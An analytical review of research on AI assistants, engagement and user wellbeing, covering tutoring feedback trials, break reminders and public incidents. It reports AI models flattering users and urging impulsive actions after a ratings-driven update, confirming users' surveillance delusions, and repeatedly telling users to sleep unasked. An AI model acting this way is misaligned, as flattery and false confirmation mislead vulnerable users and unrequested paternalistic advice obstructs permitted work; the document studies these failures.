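The mildest intervention changes only what a system offers. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read certain news articles and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained one recommender on each kind of answer and tested both on new participants, giving each person one recommendation. The recommender trained on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the one trained on actual preferences was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

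The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles. Recommendations based on people's ideal preferences were accepted by 40 percent, compared with 52 percent for those based on their actual preferences, which reduced clicks by nearly a quarter. People also enjoyed the ideal articles less (3.5 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). But they felt better off for having read them (3.9 against 3.2) and were more likely to think their time was well spent (4.3 against 3.9). They also said they would pay 19 percent more a month for the service and were slightly more willing to use it again.

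When offered the article that supposedly best matched what they would like to want, 60 percent of people turned it down, expecting a random article from a set of ten instead. Khambatta and colleagues then had everyone read the recommended article anyway, which no real platform could do.

The result supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that clicks are a poor guide to what serves users. It does not measure present bias, because participants gave their actual and ideal ratings at the same time and never reversed an earlier plan. Someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance may also say that it did them good, whether or not they save any money.

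### Telling people what an answer costs them

A system can also show people what they have been doing, but the information alone may not be enough to change their behavior. Zimmermann, in *Your screen time app is keeping track*, followed 242 people and found that tracking screen time made them more aware of their phone use but was less likely to reduce it.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback that also explained what the facts meant. In the study, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without help. They knew in advance that there would be a test. One group practised without AI. The others had an assistant that offered guidance by default but, unlike the tutoring chatbot in the Turkish trial, always gave a full answer on request.

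After each problem, some participants received short feedback written by a language model from their own record. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and pointed out something to notice about their understanding in the next problems, but it did not tell them to ask for less. Other participants earned points for effort. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for nothing or only for guidance, 5 for an intermediate result, and 1 for the full answer. The points had no monetary value. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

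| Group | People | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Test questions solved unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and reward | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by 53% and raised the odds of solving a test question by 51%. With the reward, these odds were 34% and 24% lower, but both differences could be due to chance.

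The effect was smaller than these odds ratios suggest. Across the groups, feedback lowered requests for full answers by about 5 percentage points and raised test scores by about 5 or 6 percentage points, which is one more correct answer for every three people. The odds ratios are larger because they estimate the change for a given individual, and individuals differed enormously. About 62 percent of those with an assistant never asked for a full answer.

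The results are also less certain than the headline suggests. Maier and colleagues chose in advance to test only for effects in the direction they expected, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance. Both effects of feedback would narrowly miss significance under the more usual two-sided test. The researchers tested participants straight after practice, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

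People who received feedback did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss but did not produce a gain. Even without feedback, the loss was only 3 points and could be due to chance. Losses were larger in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where 61 percent of the AI group mainly wanted answers. Having to ask explicitly for a full answer may have deterred many people, which is another reason for a tutoring product to start with hints.

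### Misperception or present bias

The earlier test for distinguishing misperception from present bias was that information changes the behaviour of a misinformed user but not of a present-biased one. Feedback worked and the reward did not, which seems to point to misperception.

But information can also stop someone who is present-biased. Suppose a student has β = 0.7, gets relief worth 10 from a full answer, and believes the later harm is 12 when it is actually 16. The student weighs the harm at 8.4, less than the relief, and asks for the answer. Once they learn the true harm, they weigh it at 11.2 and do not ask, although their β has not changed. The trial is evidence that some people underestimated the harm, but they could also have been present-biased.

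Even the evidence for misperception is incomplete. Feedback did not make participants better at predicting their test scores or at telling which of their answers were right. It may have corrected a different belief, about how much people learn from copying an answer, or it may have interrupted a routine. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with feedback (38 percent) as with the assistant alone (39 percent). But after asking for one, people asked for another on the next problem 56 percent of the time with feedback and 70 percent without it. A message of the same length that left out the explanation would have helped to separate these possibilities.

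The reward was a weak test of present bias because the points could not be exchanged for anything. In principle, an immediate reward should help a present-biased person because it arrives at the same time as the effort. Even so, the points led people to seek help of any kind on 23 percent fewer problems than with the assistant alone. The drop may have included requests for guidance, which lost them no points, so the scheme may have discouraged useful help as well as harmful help.

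Maier and colleagues suggest that general-purpose assistants could give this sort of feedback by default. After solving a problem, an assistant might mention that it was the fifth of its kind that week and offer practice on the step the student keeps skipping. Because the feedback would come after the solution, a student with a fever would still get the answer.

### Break reminders

ChatGPT already suggests breaks during long sessions, but the closest controlled test concerns social media. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) gave half of 70 iPhone users an app called Wellspent. Those users selected the apps they found problematic and set how long they could use each one before a full-screen message appeared. They also chose the message's tone and something else to do, such as reading. They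 could continue using the app once they dismissed the message.

The reminders cut use of each person's most problematic app by about 29 minutes a day (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 43). Participants also rated their phone use as less problematic. But scores on the main outcome, a questionnaire on addictive social media use, did not improve significantly, and neither did participants' confidence that they could control their use. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports on the same trial. According to Mertens and colleagues, the reminders did not affect well-being, mood or stress on average, though stress fell among people who started with the most problematic phone use.

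The trial was small and lasted three weeks, and the paper lists the company behind the app among its authors' affiliations. The 29 minutes also cover only one app, so some of that time may have gone to others, as about half did in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Still, the triangle formula would predict this result, a large fall in use with little change in well-being. ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026) describes a larger effort to repeat a 2018 finding that cutting back reduced loneliness. Those studies began with 644 iPhone users under 30 and also cast doubt on the benefit.

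### Holding people to a stated intention

*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that tries to distinguish between activities that a timer cannot, such as watching a lecture and watching a prank video. Users type what they intend to do, and the assistant asks up to two questions to make the intention more specific. It then examines the screen every two seconds. If the user strays for four seconds, it politely asks whether they want to return, and it repeats the question every 30 seconds until they do. If the user has planned a full break, opening a work document counts as straying.

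Twenty-two people used this assistant, a plain reminder of their intention every 25 minutes, and a program that only recorded their activity, each for a week. They were off task 10.4 percent of the time with the assistant and 16.6 percent with the plain reminder. They also rated their activity as closer to their intention with the assistant, at 4.44 against 4.23 on a five-point scale. The off-task comparison is somewhat circular, because the same kind of language-model judgement both triggered the alerts and decided what counted as off task. Users were only slightly more likely to be satisfied with sessions that the language model scored as more focused.

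Participants found the assistant more disruptive than either alternative. When they rated its notifications, they marked 31 percent as wrong. In a test on recorded sessions, only about 4 percent of the moments it flagged were false alarms. One likely reason for the difference is that the recordings showed off-task activity nearly half the time. If a user strays only a tenth of the time, the same error rates would make about 23 percent of flagged moments false alarms. An assistant that looks accurate in testing can therefore repeatedly interrupt focused people, and this one repeats a false alarm every half a minute unless the user corrects it.

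About half the participants also worried about privacy, and one switched the program off when dealing with payments. People who never stray from their task face the same privacy concerns. Choi and colleagues recruited only people who reported at least moderate distraction, so their results probably overstate how much an average user would gain.

### When advice provokes resistance

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) examined whether a chatbot's wording affects psychological reactance, the urge to resist being told what to do. In the study, 158 Americans imagined situations in which they were about to break a resolution. In one, they had decided to eat better after a diagnosis of high blood pressure but now wanted fast food. They told a chatbot their plan, and it objected in one of three styles. The direct version said what they should and should not do. The polite version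 suggested an alternative. The third let its disapproval slip, with an "um" or a half-finished remark, then corrected itself.

| Style | Anger (1 to 7) | Felt threat to freedom (1 to 7) | Said it would not affect their plan | Said they would change their plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.5 | 2.8 | 52% | 11% |
| Polite | 1.7 | 2.0 | 27% | 33% |
| Apparent slips | 2.4 | 2.8 | 40% | 22% |

Few people were really angry, but some resisted. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm" while admitting that it was right. By contrast, several people found the polite version bland and thought they would forget it. Some people found the slips funny and human, while others found them rude.

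Under the generous assumptions of the earlier calculation, with β = 0.7, a reminder that changes the minds of 33 percent of mistaken users is worthwhile if at least 14 percent of those who see it are mistaken. If it changes the minds of only 11 percent, at least 42 percent of those who see it must be mistaken. Both styles would probably change fewer minds in practice, because people were predicting their behaviour in imagined situations. Cox and colleagues also had no group whose chatbot did not object, so the direct version may have been better or worse than saying nothing. Every scenario involved a broken resolution, so no participant faced an unwarranted objection.

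### Limits that users can ignore

Time limits go further than advice, because the user has to act to get past them. Hoong (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Social Media*, assigned about half of 629 iPhone users to a group encouraged to limit their phone, Facebook and Instagram use to the time they had said was ideal. Users could ignore these soft limits for 15 minutes or for the rest of the day. In this group, 83 people, roughly a quarter, declined to set limits, and another 17 already had them. The limits reduced phone and Facebook use, and Facebook use was still lower a month later. The limits in the later experiment by Allcott and colleagues were usually harder to override immediately, yet 89 percent of people set them.

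Hoong also asked some participants to review their Facebook privacy settings. They changed few settings but used Facebook less. A prompt can evidently reduce use without mentioning self-control, so part of any reminder's effect may come from making people think about the product.

Fewer people use limits in some other settings. *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025) reports that about 25 percent of players of an online game used the limits they were offered, and the typical user applied them about 60 percent of the time.

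A limit that is too generous may also increase use. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set high limits may have spent longer than they otherwise would, perhaps because they treated the limit as an allowance. A student who allows themselves five full solutions a night might similarly use all five when they would otherwise have asked for three. In one of the experiments, however, people who had to choose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds for a short browsing task spent less time than people with no limit.

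Making a product less attractive can reduce use without anyone having to decide how much is enough. In a field experiment with 112 people, *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (2023) found that switching a phone's display to grey reduced screen time immediately. The drawback is that everything on the phone loses its colour, including family photographs.

### Who sets the goal and who bears the cost

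| Intervention | Who set the goal | Could users override it? | How long did researchers follow the effect? | Did they measure harm to users without a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal-preference recommender (Khambatta and colleagues) | Users, through ratings that a model learned to predict | They could decline, but had to read the article | Minutes | No, though average enjoyment fell |
| Feedback on answers (Maier and colleagues) | Researchers | Yes | Minutes | No |
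| Break reminders (Mertens and colleagues) | Users | Yes | Two weeks | No |
| Stated-intention assistant (Choi and colleagues) | Users, in each session | Yes | One week | No, as all reported distraction |
| Chatbot objections (Cox and colleagues) | Researchers, through the scenario | Yes | Stated intentions only | No |
| Soft phone limits (Hoong) | Users, with encouragement | Yes | About a month | Not reported |

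None of these interventions is a refusal. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most, but one trial isolated the effect of choosing one's own goal. ScienceAlert reported that researchers in India and Spain followed 149 volunteers for 35 days, let some choose how much to reduce their screen time, and gave others a set goal. Phone use fell further on average among those who chose.

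The last column has the largest gap, though some of the studies come close to filling it. Maier and colleagues found no sign that feedback worked differently for confident and unconfident people, so at least it did not mainly affect people who were less biased, as the drink labels did. But an equal effect on everyone still does harm if some people were already using the assistant sensibly. Economic research on commitment devices has a similar gap. Ek and Samahita note that most of it focuses on people accepting too little commitment, not too much.

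To find such harm, researchers could first ask participants whether they are content with their use, then randomly assign reminders to some of those who are. They could later ask the people who got reminders what they had been doing when one appeared and whether they wished they had carried on.

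## Evidence from assistants in public use

The trials of assistants and reminders involved at most a few thousand people each. The companies that run assistants hold records of far more conversations, and users complain in public when an assistant changes. This evidence covers both assistants that pleased users too much and ones that resisted them without good reason. It rarely shows what the same people would have done with a different assistant, because in most cases nobody assigned users to assistants at random.

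### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

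OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured it. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

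OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test had a comparison group, but it measured immediate satisfaction. It may well have measured this correctly, since participants in the trials of sycophancy also rated flattering replies more highly. Testing more users in the same way might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

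However, users could evidently see some of the harm within a weekend of public use, though it had not shown up in OpenAI's ratings. One possible reason is that a thumbs-up applies to a single reply, and people may enjoy one compliment but become suspicious after the tenth.

The incident is strong evidence that a worse assistant can score higher on measures of user satisfaction. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI also did not report how many people acted on bad advice that weekend. Like the sycophancy trials, the episode points to misperception rather than present bias. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

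### High ratings for conversations that may harm users

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for similar problems in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They call a person "disempowered" if a conversation leaves them holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly counted conversations with the potential for such harm, for example when a user asks Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and sends them unchanged.

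One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a more capable one graded the rest. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

| What the conversation contained | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 1 in 2,100 |
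| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use. Where false beliefs were involved, Claude usually agreed with what the user already suspected rather than inventing something new. In some conversations, users claimed that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED".

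In a separate analysis, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, the share was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

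The low ratings partly result from how the researchers identified these cases. They looked for expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from someone who had sent a message Claude had drafted. A person who has just written that is unlikely to add a thumbs-up. The result therefore doesn't show that ratings usually reveal such harm, since many people who regret a message will never return to the conversation to say so.

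The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more worrying because most of these people did not realise that anything had gone wrong. Their problem is misperception, so asking them later whether they regretted the conversation would not have helped either. Present bias could explain some of the regretted messages, since Claude spared the user an unpleasant task and the harm came later. But the user may instead have misjudged how the other person would react, and the transcripts do not record what users had planned beforehand.

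Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group to show what people would have believed without Claude. Someone who already suspected a plot might have found agreement on an internet forum. The higher ratings could also reflect the kind of person who has these conversations. The pattern held across subjects, so subject matter alone doesn't explain it. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and the study couldn't show how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Potential disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, especially from about June. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed.

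A common alternative to training on raw thumbs ratings is to use a preference model, which learns to predict which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering response, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. Using this preference model therefore encouraged disempowerment less than users' ratings would suggest, but did not reduce it.

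Because severe cases are rare, an assistant is limited in what it can do about them individually. Suppose a monitor caught 90 percent of the conversations with severe potential for false beliefs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 684 severe cases and about 10,000 others. If a wrong refusal does a user 8 units of harm, as in the earlier error-cost calculation, refusing everyone flagged would do more good than harm only if it prevented more than about 117 units of harm per severe case. A refusal could conceivably do that for someone about to cut off their family over a delusion. But training an assistant not to confirm things it can't know would protect the same person, without requiring it to work out who is vulnerable.

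### Advice to go to bed

In spring 2026, many users reported that Claude was telling them to sleep or rest. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) found hundreds of such reports on Reddit. Claude told one person to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another said that at about 8:30 in the morning, Claude often told them to go to sleep and suggested continuing the next day. Some users found the advice thoughtful and others annoying. According to longform.social, the behaviour dated from at least March and affected models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

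Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, called Claude's habit of telling users to sleep a "bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models, so it was not a policy Anthropic had chosen. Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep* adds that Claude had often told McAllister to sleep during the day, and that he thought it could be "too coddling at times". Outside experts suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training data, following hidden instructions, or winding up conversations that had grown too long for it to process. Some users suspected Anthropic wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers this unlikely, partly because Claude has no information about how much a person uses it.

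As a rough guide, the earlier calculation found that a reminder causing each user a loss of 0.2 was worthwhile only if at least 19 percent of the people who saw it were making a mistake. If half the advice to sleep arrives in the daytime, when it helps nobody, then for the advice to be worthwhile, at least 37 percent of those who get it at night must be mistaken about staying up. If Claude also repeats the advice three times without persuading anyone new, the loss rises to 0.6 per user. On the earlier assumptions, the average gain would be at most 0.54 even if everyone awake at night were making a mistake, so the advice would do more harm than good.

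Nobody has published figures on how many users were annoyed when Claude told them to go to bed. Reddit probably exaggerates the annoyance, because people who took the advice and slept well had little reason to post about it. The reports do show that an assistant can give this advice without knowing the time of day, the most basic relevant fact. A reliable clock would prevent Claude from giving it in the morning, but Claude would still give it to a nurse working a night shift.

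It is unclear whether later models stopped doing this. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list several new models between late May and September 1, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, and do not mention a fix. But the notes mostly describe new features, so they could easily have left out a change in conversational habits.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI took GPT-4o away from most users in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. After protests, it restored the model for paying customers within days. In September, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and protests broke out again.

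The protesters objected to GPT-4o's removal for several reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Others objected to losing the choice itself, including one who compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who pulls away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

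Others saw the attachment as evidence against the model. Wu notes that OpenAI had presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment a safety concern.

The protests cannot settle this disagreement, because people would protest losing either a good companion or a harmful habit. If critics count every protest as a symptom, users have no way to show that the model was helping them. But users' grief at losing a model does not show that it was good for them. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warmer models grew more attached without any measurable change in their emotional health. The model may have helped some users and harmed others.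 *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes an interview with a psychologist who thought that a friendly chatbot could help some isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, while others might grieve for it as they would for a friend.

The numbers are equally ambiguous. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate their distress. Wu collected 61,846 original posts up to March 2026, but only ones with the protesters' own hashtag, so the sample largely misses contented users of newer models. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final withdrawal, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people. However, OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so most users could not have chosen it,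 and the figure is weak evidence of how many would have.

OpenAI justified the final withdrawal of GPT-4o by saying that most use had moved to GPT-5.2 and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had asked for. It did not cite harm to users as a reason. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", so it recognised that an assistant can also resist too much.

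OpenAI could have run a better test with little effort. It could have withdrawn GPT-4o from a random half of its remaining users a month before the others, then asked both groups about their work, friendships and mood. After several months, when the shock had passed, it could have asked the first group again to find out how many still wanted the model back.

### What companies say they aim for

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that its goal was not to hold people's attention. It said it cared more about whether users had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. But it also tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, and hoped that satisfied users would subscribe for the long term.

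But return visits do not prove that users benefit, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed with their model. A student who keeps returning for finished solutions would count as a success on this measure, as would one who returns for good explanations.

The same announcement introduced ChatGPT's break reminders. During a long session, a message asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither lets the user say the reminder was unwelcome, so OpenAI can't learn from the buttons how often the reminders interrupt people for no good reason. OpenAI also said ChatGPT should help people think through a question such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than give them an answer. This could prevent some of the harm that Sharma and colleagues found, though it would frustrate someone who has thought about the question for months and wants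 a frank opinion.

Anthropic introduced its own reminders in July 2026, but left it to users to turn them on.

| | ChatGPT's reminders, as announced in 2025 | Claude's reminders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that they will appear? | OpenAI | The user |
| What triggers them? | A long session | A total amount of time in one day, or opening Claude during quiet hours |
| Can the user continue? | Yes | Yes |

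Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* states that neither of Claude's controls is "a hard lock". Users choose the times themselves, so a nurse who works nights can set quiet hours for the morning, and people who never wanted a reminder don't see one. But naive users have no reason to turn the controls on. ChatGPT's reminders reach those users, but they also interrupt everyone else who has a long session. Neither company's announcement gives any results.

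The Claude controls came with a dashboard that summarises how a person has used Claude. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), the dashboard sometimes asks users to reflect, for example by naming a task they would rather do themselves even though Claude would be quicker. This is close to what an assistant would need to ask the student on Sunday. But Anthropic also says it uses the dashboard's information for nothing else. If so, a student who answered "my problem sets" would still get finished solutions on Thursday unless they gave Claude a separate instruction.

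Anthropic also publishes most of the standing instructions it gives Claude in its consumer apps. In April 2026, the instructions for Opus 4.7 included a mild form of resistance to engagement. They told Claude not to ask users to stay, or try to get another message from them, once they had indicated that they were ready to stop. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, took this as an attempt to make Claude less pushy.

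Anthropic apparently dropped several rules against encouraging further conversation from the instructions for Fable 5.1, released in September. According to an AI-generated summary of the changes that Willison (2026) published in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the instructions no longer explicitly tell Claude not to thank people for reaching out, invite them to continue or repeat that it is willing to talk. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 for a birthday banner, it made one and then asked whether to add a name or change the colours. That question could be useful to a parent planning a party, and a single example can't show a trend. Anthropic may also still want Claude to avoid the behaviours covered by the dropped rules. Developers can remove an instruction because a new model no longer needs it, and Willison found that Anthropic leaves some of Claude's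 instructions unpublished.

Both companies also have longer documents on how their models should behave, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers often generate training examples from such documents, as Sharma and colleagues explain, so the wording can influence what an assistant does. The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI still released a sycophantic model that month because it had not tested for sycophancy before the launch.

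### People who call themselves dependent

Companies and researchers could also ask people whether they use assistants too much, but the answer depends on how they ask. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four of them, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Yet these same people tended to disagree with the statements in existing questionnaires that measure such dependence. Their typical response to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was on the "disagree" side of the scale.

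Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not capture what young people mean by dependence. Many of the statements come from addiction research and describe distress, such as being unable to bear losing access. The participants talked more about using chatbots constantly, saving effort and handing over their thinking. Only five of the 74 used them for companionship. A questionnaire designed to measure emotional attachment could easily miss a student who no longer starts an essay alone.

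The participants' own view isn't necessarily more accurate. People who called themselves dependent were also more enthusiastic about chatbots and more likely to say that chatbots made their lives easier, so some may have meant only that they found chatbots indispensable. The survey did not measure whether participants' skills had declined, and participants answered it only once.

Some of the answers sound like present bias. One participant admitted turning to chatbots too quickly despite knowing it would probably be good to do the work unaided. Another knew the information would be no help "further down the road" but used the chatbot to "just get it over with". These people appear to understand the later consequences, so misperception is a less likely explanation. But they did not say what they would have chosen in advance, and some may have reasonably judged that the assignment was not worth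 the effort.

People who felt dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups. A reminder that appears only after a long session would therefore miss many dependent users, such as a student who gets ten finished solutions in ten one-minute visits.
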